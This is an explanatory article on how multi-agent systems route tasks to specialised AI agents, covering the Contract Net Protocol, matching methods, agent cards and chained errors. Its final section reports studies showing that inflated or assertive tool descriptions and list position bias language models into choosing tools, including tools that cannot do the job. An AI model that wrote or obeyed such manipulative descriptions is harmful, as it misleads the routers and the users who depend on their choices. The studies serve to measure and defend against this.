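# Routing tasks to specialised AI agents by capability, authority and past performance, and how it fails

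## What does it mean to route a task to an AI agent role?

Task routing, in a system of several AI agents, is the decision about which agent takes a piece of work. A company might run one agent that answers customers' questions, another that corrects invoices and another that pays out money. When a request arrives, a person or a program has to choose among them, and that choice determines who writes the reply, which records the agent can read or change, and how much money it can move. The problem is older than language models, the programs trained on large amounts of text that most such agents now use. Computer scientists were designing bidding schemes for sharing work between machines in the 1970s.

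### Agents, roles and routers

An agent is a language model with tools and instructions that acts in several steps towards a goal. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a database search or a payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the same three parts (model, tools, instructions) and excludes simple chatbots because the model in them does not control the course of the work. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses a stricter definition. It reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a system a "workflow" if programmers have fixed the path in code. Under this definition, routing is itself a workflow that classifies an input and sends it to a specialised follow-up task.

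A role is the job an agent does: its field, its tools, its permissions and the output that others expect of it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a developer defines each specialised "subagent" in one file, according to Anthropic's documentation. The file must have a name and a description, and it can also set the tools, the model and the permission mode, with the agent's instructions underneath. The main model uses the descriptions to decide when to hand over work. A built-in subagent called Explore, for instance, can search and read code but cannot change it. The role and the model are separable, so a developer can swap the model and leave the rest of the file alone, or write two files that name the same model and grant it different tools.

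A task is a piece of work that an agent can take on and report back on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics in which tasks differ, including how hard the result is to check and whether it can be undone. Sending an email, for example, is harder to undo than drafting one. The paper uses "delegation" to mean handing over authority and responsibility as well as splitting up work.

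The router decides which agent gets a task. It can be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. An orchestrator splits work into tasks, routes them and assembles the results. Anthropic built its Research product this way, with a lead agent coordinating specialised subagents that run in parallel. A help desk that only passes each request to the right place needs a router but not an orchestrator.

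The system's designer must also decide which agent is responsible for the answer once a specialist has the task. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two arrangements. In a handoff, the specialist takes over the conversation. In the other arrangement, a manager agent calls the specialist as a helper and stays responsible for the final reply. The router may pick the same specialist in both cases, but the customer deals with the specialist after a handoff and with the manager otherwise.

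### Which model, which tool, which role

Role routing means choosing which agent role takes a task, and each role has its own tools and permissions. It differs from model routing, which means choosing which language model answers a query, usually to reduce cost. A typical model router is RouteLLM, which *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) describes as a set of classifiers trained on human preferences to predict which of two models will give the better response. Role routing also differs from tool choice, which happens during an agent's work, when the model picks the next function to call.

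For example, sending a refund request to a different role can change how much the agent may pay out. Sending it to a cheaper model changes the price of the answer and perhaps its quality, but not that limit.

The terms in use don't clearly separate choosing a role from choosing a model or a tool. Anthropic gives two examples of routing: sending refund requests and technical questions to different processes with different prompts and tools, and sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Only the first resembles role routing. OpenAI's software kit for agents presents each handoff as a function the model can call, so a handoff to a refund agent appears as a tool named "transfer_to_refund_agent". The model makes what looks like an ordinary tool call, and a different agent takes over. The title *Agent-as-a-Router* can also mislead, because the router in that paper chooses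 among models for coding tasks, not among agents.

The notation in *EvoRoute* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates role routing from model routing and tool choice. I is the set of roles (web browser, coder and so on), L is the pool of available models and T is the set of tools. Model routing means choosing the map φ: I → L, which assigns each role a model. Role routing means choosing the scheduler μ, where μ(t) is the role active at step t. Tool choice means choosing from T.

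In most systems that Zhang and colleagues survey, people fix φ, the assignment of models to roles, in advance. One system, for example, runs its web-browsing role on GPT-4o and its planner on o3-mini. EvoRoute instead chooses a model at every step, based on logged results from similar steps. On demanding agent benchmarks, it cut execution cost by up to 80% while maintaining or improving performance. EvoRoute doesn't change μ, which selects the role, so the saving isn't evidence that a system picks its roles well. None of the nine symbols in Zhang and colleagues' definition of an agent system stands for what a role is permitted to decide.

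Much of the measured evidence on routing concerns the choice of model, and how far it applies to roles is an open question. One reason for caution is that model choices interact across roles. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) found in its experiments that the best model for one role depended on which models filled the other roles, because a planner's output affects how well the next agent can do. A router that picks the best model for each call in isolation can therefore miss the best combination.

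Routing also involves deciding first whether a task needs an agent at all. In an example from *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026), a language model correctly answered a factual multiple-choice question in 2.1 seconds, while an agent took 123.9 seconds to search and reason its way to the same answer. In *Towards Generalized Routing*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine both decisions in one system at China Mobile but keep them as separate stages. Their router first looks for a specialised agent that fits the request. If it finds none, it chooses among general models by expected performance and cost. The agent stage matters, they argue, because choosing an unsuitable agent can trigger further calls and spread errors down the workflow.

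### The Contract Net Protocol

The classic treatment of role routing is *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which considers a network of processors, or nodes, with no central controller. Nodes with tasks to hand out must find the most appropriate idle nodes to do them, which Smith called the connection problem. Smith's solution works like tendering for a building contract. A node acts as manager for the tasks it gives out and as contractor for the tasks it accepts, often both at once, and nobody assigns these roles in advance.

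Smith's worked example, which ran in simulation, is a network of sensors and processors that builds a map of vehicle traffic. Node 25 has processing power but no sensors, and needs other nodes to supply it with signals. It begins by broadcasting a task announcement, which has four slots:

- The eligibility specification restricts who may bid. Here a bidder must have a sensor and must be located in area A.
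- The task abstraction is a short description that lets other nodes compare this task with rival offers. Here it gives the type of task and the manager's position.
- The bid specification lists what a bid has to contain: the bidder's position, and the name and type of each of its sensors.
- The expiration time is the deadline for bids.

Every node that receives the announcement checks whether it is eligible and ranks the task against others on offer. Only idle nodes bid. In the traffic network, a sensor node looks for the nearest manager to reduce communication problems, so it waits until just before the deadline to bid in case a closer one appears. Node 42 then sends a bid that gives its position and describes its three sensors.

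Node 25 ranks the bids it has received by a different criterion from the bidders', because it needs a good mix of sensor types spread across its area as well as short links. A contract forms only when each side has selected the other. The manager can award the contract before the deadline, as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid. In the example, the award to node 42 names two of its three sensors.

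The contractor then does the work and sends interim reports on partial results, then a final report. The manager can terminate the contract before the work is finished. A contractor can also divide its task, announce the pieces and become the manager of the nodes that win them. This subcontracting produces a hierarchy that no one designed in advance.

In Smith's protocol, an announcement may draw no bids because every node is busy, because none is eligible, or because the eligible ones prefer other work. The lack of bids doesn't show which reason applies, so the manager can demand an immediate reply that explains it. The manager can wait and announce again if the nodes are busy, but may have to loosen the requirements if none is eligible. When a manager has already identified the right node, it can skip the bidding and send a directed award, which the node may refuse if it gives a reason.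 If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and announce the task again.

The main alternative to open bidding is a central broker. In the Open Agent Architecture, which SRI International developed in the late 1990s, each agent registered its capabilities with a central facilitator, and requests between agents went through it. A blackboard is a similar but looser arrangement in which requests are posted in a shared space. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) presents a version in which a main agent posts what it needs and each helper agent decides whether to respond. In one example, three of the eight helpers responded.

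Today's routers still face most of Smith's questions: who is eligible, what information to compare, what to do when no suitable agent is free, and who will notice a failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the protocol to language-model agents, whose bids include an estimated completion time, a confidence level and the resources they need. Its sample code allows ten seconds for replies. Tomašev and colleagues expect central registries of agents to scale badly and argue for markets in which agents bid. Claude Code ordinarily delegates without bidding. Its main model picks a subagent from the written descriptions, which is closer to Smith's directed award.

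Other difficulties are new, or at least much larger than they were in 1980. Smith assumed that every node could already send messages to every other. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) points out that on an open network, a manager must first discover that a suitable contractor exists. A platform that hosts many independent agents has the same problem with each request, so *VISAGENT* (2026) treats choosing an agent as service discovery, which happens before any agent starts work.

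Bids have also become harder to trust. Node 42 either has a given type of sensor or does not, but a language-model agent's skills are often qualitative and succeed only with some probability. *COALESCE* (2025) notes that this makes proposals harder to judge. The original protocol has no way to verify claimed capabilities, which *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) aims to fix. The same doubt applies to an agent card, the machine-readable description in which an agent states its skills and how to call it.

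In the exchange between nodes 25 and 42, the manager also doesn't check whether the bidder is permitted to do the work or how its earlier contracts turned out. Smith left the contents of the slots to the designer, so a designer could add both checks. Agents that spend a company's money need them, though a network of traffic sensors had little need for them.

### A refund of 1,800 dollars

Suppose a company has charged a customer twice and owes them $1,800. The refund request reaches a router, which can send it to one of four agents or to the human manager who oversees them. This setting is ordinary, and OpenAI's documentation uses a similar example in which a triage agent chooses between a billing agent and a refund agent. OpenAI also recommends human oversight of large refunds until an agent has proved reliable.

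| Role | May refund up to | Past tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | $100 | not given |
| Billing agent | $500 | 45 of 50 |
| Finance agent A | $5,000 | 18 of 20 |
| Finance agent B | $5,000 | 3 of 3 |
| Human manager | above the four agents | not given |

The router chooses an agent by field, capabilities, authority and track record. Field is the kind of work a role exists for, and a double charge could count as support, billing or finance. Capabilities are what an agent can do successfully, such as finding the duplicate payment and reversing it. Authority is what the agent is permitted to do, and an agent may be able to issue a refund without having permission to. Track record is the logged outcomes of earlier tasks, which are useful only so far as they predict the outcome of the next one. Even a router that weighs all four sensibly can fail later. Its feedback is distorted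 because it includes only the chosen agent's result, not the results the others would have had. An agent can drift from its role while its description stays the same, so the router goes on choosing an agent that no longer behaves as described. Accountability can also be unclear. If the 1,800 dollars go to the wrong account, the fault may lie with the agent that paid, the router that chose it or the people who set its limit.

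## How does a router match a task to an agent's field and capabilities?

A router can match a task to a role by following written rules, comparing the task's text with each role description, prompting a language model to choose from the descriptions, or using a small model trained for the job. All of these methods depend on the information the router has about the task, and the name of a field is usually not enough.

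### Field and required capabilities

Support, billing and finance could all take a request from the customer to whom the company owes $1,800, so field alone doesn't settle who should handle it. Requests within one field can also need different capabilities. An agent that can read payment records and explain them can help a customer who asks why a charge appears twice, but a customer who wants the money back needs an agent that can also reverse a payment.

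It helps to write the requirements as a list. For this refund, the agent must be able to:

- find both charges in the card processor's records;
- tell a duplicate charge from two separate purchases;
- reverse a payment;
- confirm the result to the customer.

An agent is a candidate only if it has every capability the task requires. In set notation, this is R ⊆ C(a), where R is the set of required capabilities and C(a) is the set that agent a has. Suppose the support agent can issue small refunds but cannot open the card processor's records, which the task requires. It fails, even though refunds are within its field. The billing agent and both finance agents pass. The billing agent's $500 limit doesn't matter at this stage because it is a limit on authority.

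Whether a language-model agent qualifies for a task is rarely as clear-cut as it was for Smith's sensor nodes, and few requests list their requirements. Most routers therefore estimate from the wording how well an agent fits, which causes many of their errors.

### Names and pattern rules

In the simplest case, the user names the agent. *Work Routing*, a documentation page for the coding-agent tool Squad, describes a coordinator that starts there and then works through two further checks:

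1. If the user has named an agent, that agent gets the work.
2. Otherwise the coordinator looks in a table of file patterns. A change to a file under "src/api" goes to the Backend agent, for example, and a change to a test file goes to the Tester. If several patterns match, the most specific one wins.
3. If no pattern matches, the coordinator consults files that list which agents have which skills, such as authentication.

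Work that still has no clear owner goes to an agent called Lead for triage. The coordinator logs each decision with its reason, so a developer can find the exact rule that routed an issue to Backend.

Rules suit file paths because a path either matches a pattern or does not. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) tested role routing at IBM and found that requests in ordinary language are harder to route this way. Their system helps engineers monitor IT systems, and its router chooses among four specialised agents. It applies keyword rules first and asks a language model only if no rule matches. Most requests for a data query began with phrases like "Show me", and the rules either sent these to the agent that draws charts or found no match. The language model alone routed most of them correctly. The combined router did worse than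 the language model alone because the model never received requests that matched a keyword.

The overall accuracy largely hid this problem. Of the 351 test requests, 289 were to map one database schema onto another, and almost all of these started with the word "map". A router that sent every request to the mapping agent would have been 82% accurate. Siddharth and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1. An agent's F1 score combines precision (the share of requests sent to it that belonged there) with recall (the share of requests belonging to it that were sent there). Macro-F1 averages these scores over the agents, so a rarely used agent counts as much as a busy one. The router that always chooses mapping scores 0.23, against 0.83 for the language model. Similarly, if most of a company's customers ask for password resets, its router could have excellent accuracy and still misroute nearly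 every refund request.

### Similarity between task and description

A router can avoid hand-written rules by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The router embeds every role description once and stores the results. When a task arrives, it embeds the task, computes the cosine similarity between the task vector t and each role vector r, and ranks the roles by score:

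sim(t, r) = (t · r) / (‖t‖ ‖r‖)

Here t · r is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖t‖ is the length of t. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the refund request has the vector (2, 1), the billing description (1, 1) and the finance description (1, 2), the scores are 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 for billing and 4/5 = 0.80 for finance, so the router picks billing.

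A router can compare a task with each agent's description by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is fast and copes with new phrasings. But cosine similarity measures how similar two texts are in topic, and an agent can match on topic without being able to do the work. A description such as "answers questions about refunds but cannot issue them" would probably score well against a refund request.

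Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSearchBench*, measured the gap between how well agents' descriptions match a task and how well the agents perform it. They collected 9,759 agents from public platforms such as OpenAI's GPT store, ran shortlisted agents on test tasks and had a language model grade the results. For concrete tasks, about 38% of the top five agents picked by the best retrieval method could do the work. When the method had only a general statement of the goal, the figure fell to 21%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since Wu and colleagues ran each concrete task on only 20 agents and probably counted capable agents outside that group as misses. Even so, similarity between task and description looks more useful for narrowing a large pool of agents than for making the final choice. Inflated descriptions would make the matches less reliable, but even an honest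 description can be a poor guide to how well an agent performs.

### A language model that reads the descriptions

A router can also put the task and all the agent descriptions into a prompt and ask a language model to name the best agent, as Claude Code does. This method needs no training data, and adding a role takes only one more paragraph of text. In principle, it also handles the "cannot issue them" case, because the model reads the whole sentence.

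The main difficulty is choosing from a long list. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) studied a workplace assistant with 110 agents and a total of 584 tools. Its router picks a tool within an agent, so the task is somewhere between tool choice and role routing. When users named the tool they wanted, F1 stayed above 90% at every catalogue size. When they only described the need ("email the team about Monday's deadline"), GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 58% with 51 tools to 42% with all 584. Recall fell much further than precision, so the model's main error was leaving out suitable tools. Newer models may cope better, though all three tested declined in the same way.

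An embedding search can shorten the list of tools before the model chooses. When the model chose from only the 20 most similar tools, F1 rose from 42% to about 53% on the full catalogue and from 28% to 44% on 1,435 real user requests. A keyword search lowered F1 from 42% to 33%, because tools in different agents share so much vocabulary.

Some of the decline remains even when the shortlist contains every right answer. Gillespie and Perry built such a shortlist artificially, and F1 still fell from 79% to 69% as the catalogue grew. Part of this drop comes from how F1 is measured, since the number of acceptable tools per request doubled and the model rarely picked them all. The rest comes from the model confusing similar tools.

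Two of the errors they found would matter for roles too. The model gave specific requests to general-purpose agents, which accounted for 19% of its picks without a shortlist and 4% with one. It also favoured candidates near the top of the list. Shuffling the shortlist lowered F1 by about two points, so the order in which a developer lists roles can affect which one gets the work.

Choosing an agent first and then a tool within it reached only 48%, which is better than the full list but worse than the shortlist of tools. The model tended to select a single agent, and if it was the wrong one, the second step could not correct the mistake.

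### Small models trained to route

Developers can also train a small model on examples of correct matches. This model is cheaper and faster to run than a large general one, and it can learn distinctions that matter in a particular system. What it learns depends on what counts as a correct match in the examples.

#### Matching on the full instructions

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRouter*, trained a router to select skills, which are packages of instructions that a coding agent can load for a task. Like a role, a skill has a name, a short description and a long body of instructions, but it has no permissions of its own, so selecting a skill is not role routing. The pool held about 80,000 skills, and the main test used 75 tasks for which experts had identified the skills needed.

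SkillRouter first uses an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters to retrieve the 20 skills closest to the task. A second model of the same size then reads the task together with each candidate and ranks the candidates. SkillRouter ranked a needed skill first for 74% of tasks, compared with 68% for the best untrained pair of models, which was 13 times larger.

More generally, accuracy depends on what the router reads. When Zheng and colleagues hid the body and left only the name and description, accuracy fell by 37 to 44 points in the untrained systems they compared. Better descriptions recovered only part of the loss. The median description had 21 words and the median body 704, so descriptions unsurprisingly left out details the choice depended on. The same may well hold for agents, whose routers often read a sentence or two about each role instead of its full instructions.

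To find out whether better matching leads to better work, Zheng and colleagues gave the selected skills to four coding agents. Each agent attempted each task three times, which makes 900 runs per condition:

| Skill provided | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| Top choice of the best untrained router | 25.8% |
| Top choice of SkillRouter | 27.6% |
| Skills chosen by experts | 32.7% |

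In two showcase tasks, success depended heavily on the choice of skill. The first task was to audit a project's software dependencies. All 12 runs failed with the general dependency-security skill chosen by the untrained router, while all 12 succeeded with the offline vulnerability-scanning skill chosen by SkillRouter. The second task was to index a video tutorial by its spoken content. None of the 12 runs succeeded with a skill for exploring videos, but nine did with a speech-to-text skill.

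These cases are not representative. SkillRouter had about 16 more successful runs in 900 than the other router, but it gained 21 on the two showcase tasks and was about five behind on the other 73 combined. Zheng and colleagues present the cases as illustrations and include one that went the other way, a heating and cooling controller on which successes fell from eight to four. The showcase tasks establish that a plausible but wrong match can block a task completely, but they are weak evidence of how often a better router prevents this. Giving the agents any well-matched skill helped far more than switching from one router to the other.

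#### Learning from what the agents retrieve

SkillRouter learns which skill suits a task from the text of both. Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* that text is not enough. They trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters, in two stages, to choose among 11 search agents for domains including finance, law, health, genomics and physics, along with general web and academic search.

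The supervised stage used 56,000 queries, which language models had labelled with the right agent or agents by judging each query. After this stage the router agreed with the labels 89.4% of the time, but the labels record only which agent sounds right. For example, two general language models, Amazon's Nova Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the query "Protein structural analysis for PDB ID 1A1M" to the genomics agent, presumably because proteins sound like genomics. The PDB is the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, and the academic agent had the relevant literature. A router that has only compared queries with topics cannot learn that the genomics agent returns poor results here, even if it uses a larger model, because it never receives the results.

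The second stage therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the router makes a choice, the chosen agent runs its search, and the router receives a reward:

R = λ_src R_src + λ_con R_con, with λ_src + λ_con = 1

R_src measures how well the router's choice and search settings fit the query, and R_con measures the relevance and trustworthiness of what the agent found. Kondapalli and colleagues gave R_src the larger weight, so topic remained the main signal and the results were used to correct it. After this training on 11,000 queries, the router sent the protein query to the academic agent.

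The trained router averaged 0.771 on NDCG@10, a measure of search quality that scores the ranking of the first ten results from 0 to 1. Nova Lite averaged 0.594 and Haiku 0.552. The medians were much closer (0.960, 0.926 and 0.929), so the trained router's advantage came from a minority of difficult queries. On a subset of queries where the specialist that sounded right was a poor fit, the trained router scored 0.918, Nova Lite 0.539 and Haiku 0.490.

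The size of the gain is less certain than these figures suggest. Kondapalli and colleagues give no NDCG score for the router after supervised training alone, so it isn't clear how much reinforcement learning added. Their version of NDCG also compares each list of results with the best ordering of that same list, so ten equally mediocre results would earn a perfect score. Language models supplied the labels, the rewards and the final grades, so any bias they share could affect the whole experiment. Whatever the exact numbers, the argument about apt-sounding agents applies to any router that learns from topics alone. Such a router needs feedback from completed work, either through training or through performance statistics used when choosing an agent.

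#### Using the conversation so far

A request can also be ambiguous because the router has only the latest message. If the billing agent has tried and failed to issue the $1,800 refund, and the customer then writes "please try again", that message alone suggests sending the request back to billing.

In *ACE-Router*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a router that uses the current query and the earlier conversation to pick the candidate with the highest estimated probability. They used language models to simulate long conversations in which an assistant uses tools. Each tool call became a training example, with the preceding conversation as the input and the chosen tool as the right answer. This gave about 15,000 examples for a model of 8 billion parameters.

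One of their test cases shows why conversation history could matter for agents. A user has had an agent assess the financial risks of some trading activity, and now asks for a profitability forecast that takes account of "the sentiments and risks previously identified". The candidates include a risk-management agent and an economic forecasting agent. The message mentions risk more than once, but the history shows that the risk assessment is already done, so the router should choose the forecasting agent.

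The router chose correctly in 91.6% of 156 such agent-selection cases, although it had been trained only on tools. However, the cases were synthetic and came from the same kind of generator as the training data. The evidence that history itself helps comes from tool benchmarks. When Yao and colleagues trained a version without history, accuracy fell from 53% to 48% on one benchmark and from 60% to 52% on another.

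Simply adding the history to an embedding search lowered one embedding model's score from 41% to 35% and raised another's from 41% to 44%. A likely reason for the mixed results is that a single vector has to summarise the whole conversation and can lose the deciding detail.

### Overlapping roles, mixed tasks and tasks that fit no role

When descriptions overlap, there may be no single right answer. In Gillespie and Perry's study, the three linguists who labelled the real requests mostly agreed on which tools were relevant, but often disagreed about which of several near-equivalents was best. Overlap also corrupts training data. Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the "wrong" skills in their training examples were duplicates of the right one, and removing them raised their embedding model's accuracy by four points. A developer can merge roles that do the same job, or state in each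 description what the role does not cover. Neither helps the router choose between finance agents A and B, which have the same field and the same documented capabilities. That choice requires other information, such as their track records.

Some tasks need more than one role. The double charge might require the finance agent to return the money and the billing agent to correct the invoice, so a router that can pick only one agent will leave half the work undone. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) measures how much such a router misses in a system that explains medical check-up results. The 120 test queries needed an average of 2.31 agents each. A router limited to one agent per query covered 33% of the required agents, and even a perfect one could not have exceeded 43%. An orchestrator that could select several covered 99% and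 chose exactly the right set for 113 of the 120 queries. These figures measure the selection of agents, not the quality of the answers.

Matching is harder when a task needs a second field that it doesn't mention. One request in the SkillRouter tests was to analyse invoice images for signs of fraud. It needed a skill that extracts tables from PDF files, because the analysis could not begin without the data. Every method found fraud-detection tools and image classifiers instead. Matching on text tends to miss a prerequisite that the user has not named, and a planner that breaks the task into steps before routing is more likely to find it.

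A task may also suit none of the roles. A similarity ranking always has a top entry, even if every score is low, and a language model told to return exactly one agent, as in Yao and colleagues' agent test, also picks one regardless of fit. Unless the designer provides a way to decline, the router will misroute every unsuitable task. One solution is Squad's rule of sending unmatched work to Lead.

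*AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that chooses an action before it chooses an agent. It can call one agent, plan a sequence of several, reply directly if no agent fits, or escalate a request that raises a safety, privacy or authorisation problem. The router also produces one confidence score for the action and another for the details, such as which agent to call. If the lower score falls below a threshold, a stronger model makes the routing decision instead. This helps only if the scores are realistic, because a wrong decision with high scores is not passed to the stronger model.

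Cheng and colleagues keep this fallback separate from escalation. In the refund example, a router that can't tell whether the task belongs to billing or finance would pass the question to the stronger model. If the router is sure what the task is, but the refund is larger than any agent may approve, a stronger model can't help, so the request should go to the human manager.

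## Can a router trust what agents say about themselves?

The people who build an agent usually also write its description. Inside one company, the main risk is an honest mistake, such as overstating what the billing agent can do. Between companies, the provider (the organisation that offers an agent) also has a motive to exaggerate, because it gains work when routers choose its agent. A router can't distinguish an accurate description from an exaggerated one if the description is all it has.

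### What agent cards and tool descriptions contain

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets agents from different organisations find and call each other. Each agent publishes its card as a file at a standard web address. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026).

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists 14 fields for an agent's card. Eight are required: the agent's name, description, version, connection addresses, protocol features, input types, output types and skills. The optional fields cover the provider, documentation, an icon, authentication and signatures. Confusingly, the "capabilities" field holds protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream its reply. The "skills" field describes what the agent can do, and each entry in it has an identifier, a name, a description, keywords and sometimes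 example requests.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects language models to tools. A tool definition in the Model Context Protocol (2025) has a name, a description and an input schema, and can also have a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server, according to the June 2025 rules reproduced on the website Glama. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), still lists tools by name, title and description.

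| What a router might want to know | Agent card (A2A) | Tool definition (MCP) |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | description, skills, keywords, examples | name, description |
| How to call it | addresses, input and output types, authentication | input schema, sometimes output schema |
| How often it succeeds | no field | no field |
| Under what conditions it succeeds | no field | no field |
| What evidence supports the claim | no field | no field |
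| When someone last tested it | no field | no field |

An A2A card has no standard place for an agent's success rate, though a provider could add figures through an extension. The closest equivalent is the card's list of skills, which Google Cloud defines as things the agent is "likely to succeed at".

Public agent cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations with a card, but only ten publish one that a client following the standard can read. These counts leave out agents that companies run privately.

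### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how hidden quality can ruin a market. Buyers of used cars cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so they offer an average price. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average further. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that an open network of agents works the same way:

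1. Reliability is hidden. A router can see that an agent lists a skill, but not how often the agent succeeds at it.
2. Claims are free. The provider of an unreliable agent can publish the same card as the provider of a reliable one.
3. The router therefore has to treat every agent that lists the skill as average.
4. Reliability costs money, for computing power and testing, and brings in no extra work. Providers stop paying for it or leave the market, and the average falls.

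In Mittal's simulation, agents succeed either 92% or 55% of the time. If there are equal numbers of each and the router can't tell them apart, the router's estimate for each one is the average, 73.5%. A provider that pays to raise its agent from 55% to 92% still gets the same estimate, so it does better by keeping the money. Once every provider does the same, all the agents are at 55%.

The way out is to make false claims expensive. Let g be what a provider gains by passing off an unreliable agent as reliable, and let c be the cost of keeping up the pretence. Honest advertising pays if c > g. This form of the condition assumes that a reliable agent can prove itself for free. More generally, if proof costs the provider of a reliable agent c_H and the provider of an unreliable one c_H + c, honest advertising requires:

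c_H ≤ g and c_H + c > g

Suppose a reputation for reliability is worth $1,000 to a provider, and a reliable agent can pass a certain test for $200. The test separates reliable agents from unreliable ones if an unreliable agent would have to spend more than $1,000 to pass. If even reliable agents had to spend more than $1,000, nobody would take it. Having the two costs on either side of $1,000 makes an honest market possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the model also has outcomes in which routers keep treating all agents alike. Mittal rules these out with a further assumption about how routers interpret an agent's decision to take the test.

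The paper consists of proofs and a simulation in which Mittal set the reliabilities by hand and used no language models. It doesn't document a real agent market that has declined in this way, so the argument depends on its assumptions.

One assumption behind the collapse is that routers never learn from results. A router that logs outcomes can reward reliability by sending more work to agents that succeed, so the collapse is most plausible for first encounters and one-off jobs. Mittal accepts this and lists reputation among the remedies.

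The proofs also assume that providers know how reliable their agents are. Yet Mittal describes the typical false claim as an honest mistake by an agent that is wrong about its own abilities. A penalty can't deter a provider that doesn't know its claim is false. Testing still helps in that case, but only by showing whether the claim is true.

Most of the market argument does not apply within a single company. The company pays for all of its agents and bears the consequences when one fails, so it has little reason to deceive its own router. But reliability is still hard to judge from a description, as Wu and colleagues found when they ran agents whose descriptions matched the task.

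### Errors along a chain of agents

An agent card also has no field listing the other agents that the agent calls. In Mittal's example, a planner reviewing a contract asks agent A to extract the obligations. A asks B to summarise certain clauses, and B asks C to resolve the cross-references. If each agent is right 85% of the time, the chain is right 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 61% of the time. The planner may receive a fluent answer with no sign of an error.

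Multiplying the figures assumes that the agents fail independently. Mittal calls this an idealisation, since agents that share training data tend to fail on the same inputs. If all three agents failed on exactly the same contracts, the chain would succeed 85% of the time. If no two failed on the same contract, the chain would fail on 15% + 15% + 15% = 45% of contracts and succeed on 55%. The true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 85%, so a cautious designer who doesn't know how much their failures overlap should plan for 55%.

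When agents in a chain share weaknesses, they tend to fail on the same tasks, so fewer tasks fail overall than if their weaknesses differed. This overlap also makes cross-checking less effective, because a second agent will often repeat the first one's mistake.

The calculation also assumes that any single error spoils the final answer. A chain does better if C corrects a mistake by B, or if the designer adds a check after each step. If a check catches a share v of an agent's errors and someone corrects them, the step's success rate rises from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v). With r = 0.85 and v = 0.5, each step succeeds 92.5% of the time and the chain of three about 79%, again assuming independence. A check that only stops the work prevents wrong answers but does not raise the success rate.

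### Wording and position

Providers gain from flattering descriptions only if routers respond to them. Three sets of experiments tested whether language models do, although the models were choosing between tools, not agent roles.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, used test cases that each paired a user request with one suitable tool. They added a copy of the tool with an edited description and ran every case with the two tools in both orders. One edit added a sentence calling the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and urging the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had a similar ratio. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one for both models.

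Some other edits worked on only one of the models. Adding the name of a well-known company or person generally made GPT-4.1 use the tool more, but made little difference to Qwen. Across ten models, the most effective single edit was adding assertive sentences, such as ones calling the tool the "most effective".

These choices did little harm to the user because the two tools did the same thing. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) also tested pairs in which the praised tool could not do the job. Wang fixed the hypotheses in advance and ran the main experiments on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, the model received one request and two listings and had to call exactly one tool. The praise contained nothing anyone could check ("A world-class weather forecast tool").

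When tools were equally capable, four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable specification, such as a forecast grid of 9 km, raised that share only about as much as a single superlative.

The effect of praise depended on what the weaker tool lacked. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. When the tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. For a 300 MB file, nano picked the tool with a 5 MB limit in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because Wang separated numeric limits from other shortcomings only after seeing the data, and the numeric results come from four applications for nano and two for mini.

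Position also had a large effect. When two listings were identical, both of Wang's models chose the first more often, by 72 points. Praise could outweigh position for nano, which chose a heavily praised tool in second place in 98% of trials, against 76% for a plain tool in first place. For mini, praise and position were about equally strong. Faghih and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4.1, which used the first of two identical tools correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The preferred position varies by model. In Wang's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

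Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, studied larger choices, with ten groups of five interchangeable tools and 100 requests per group. They ran each request five times and rotated the list so that every tool came first once. Their measure of bias is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even:

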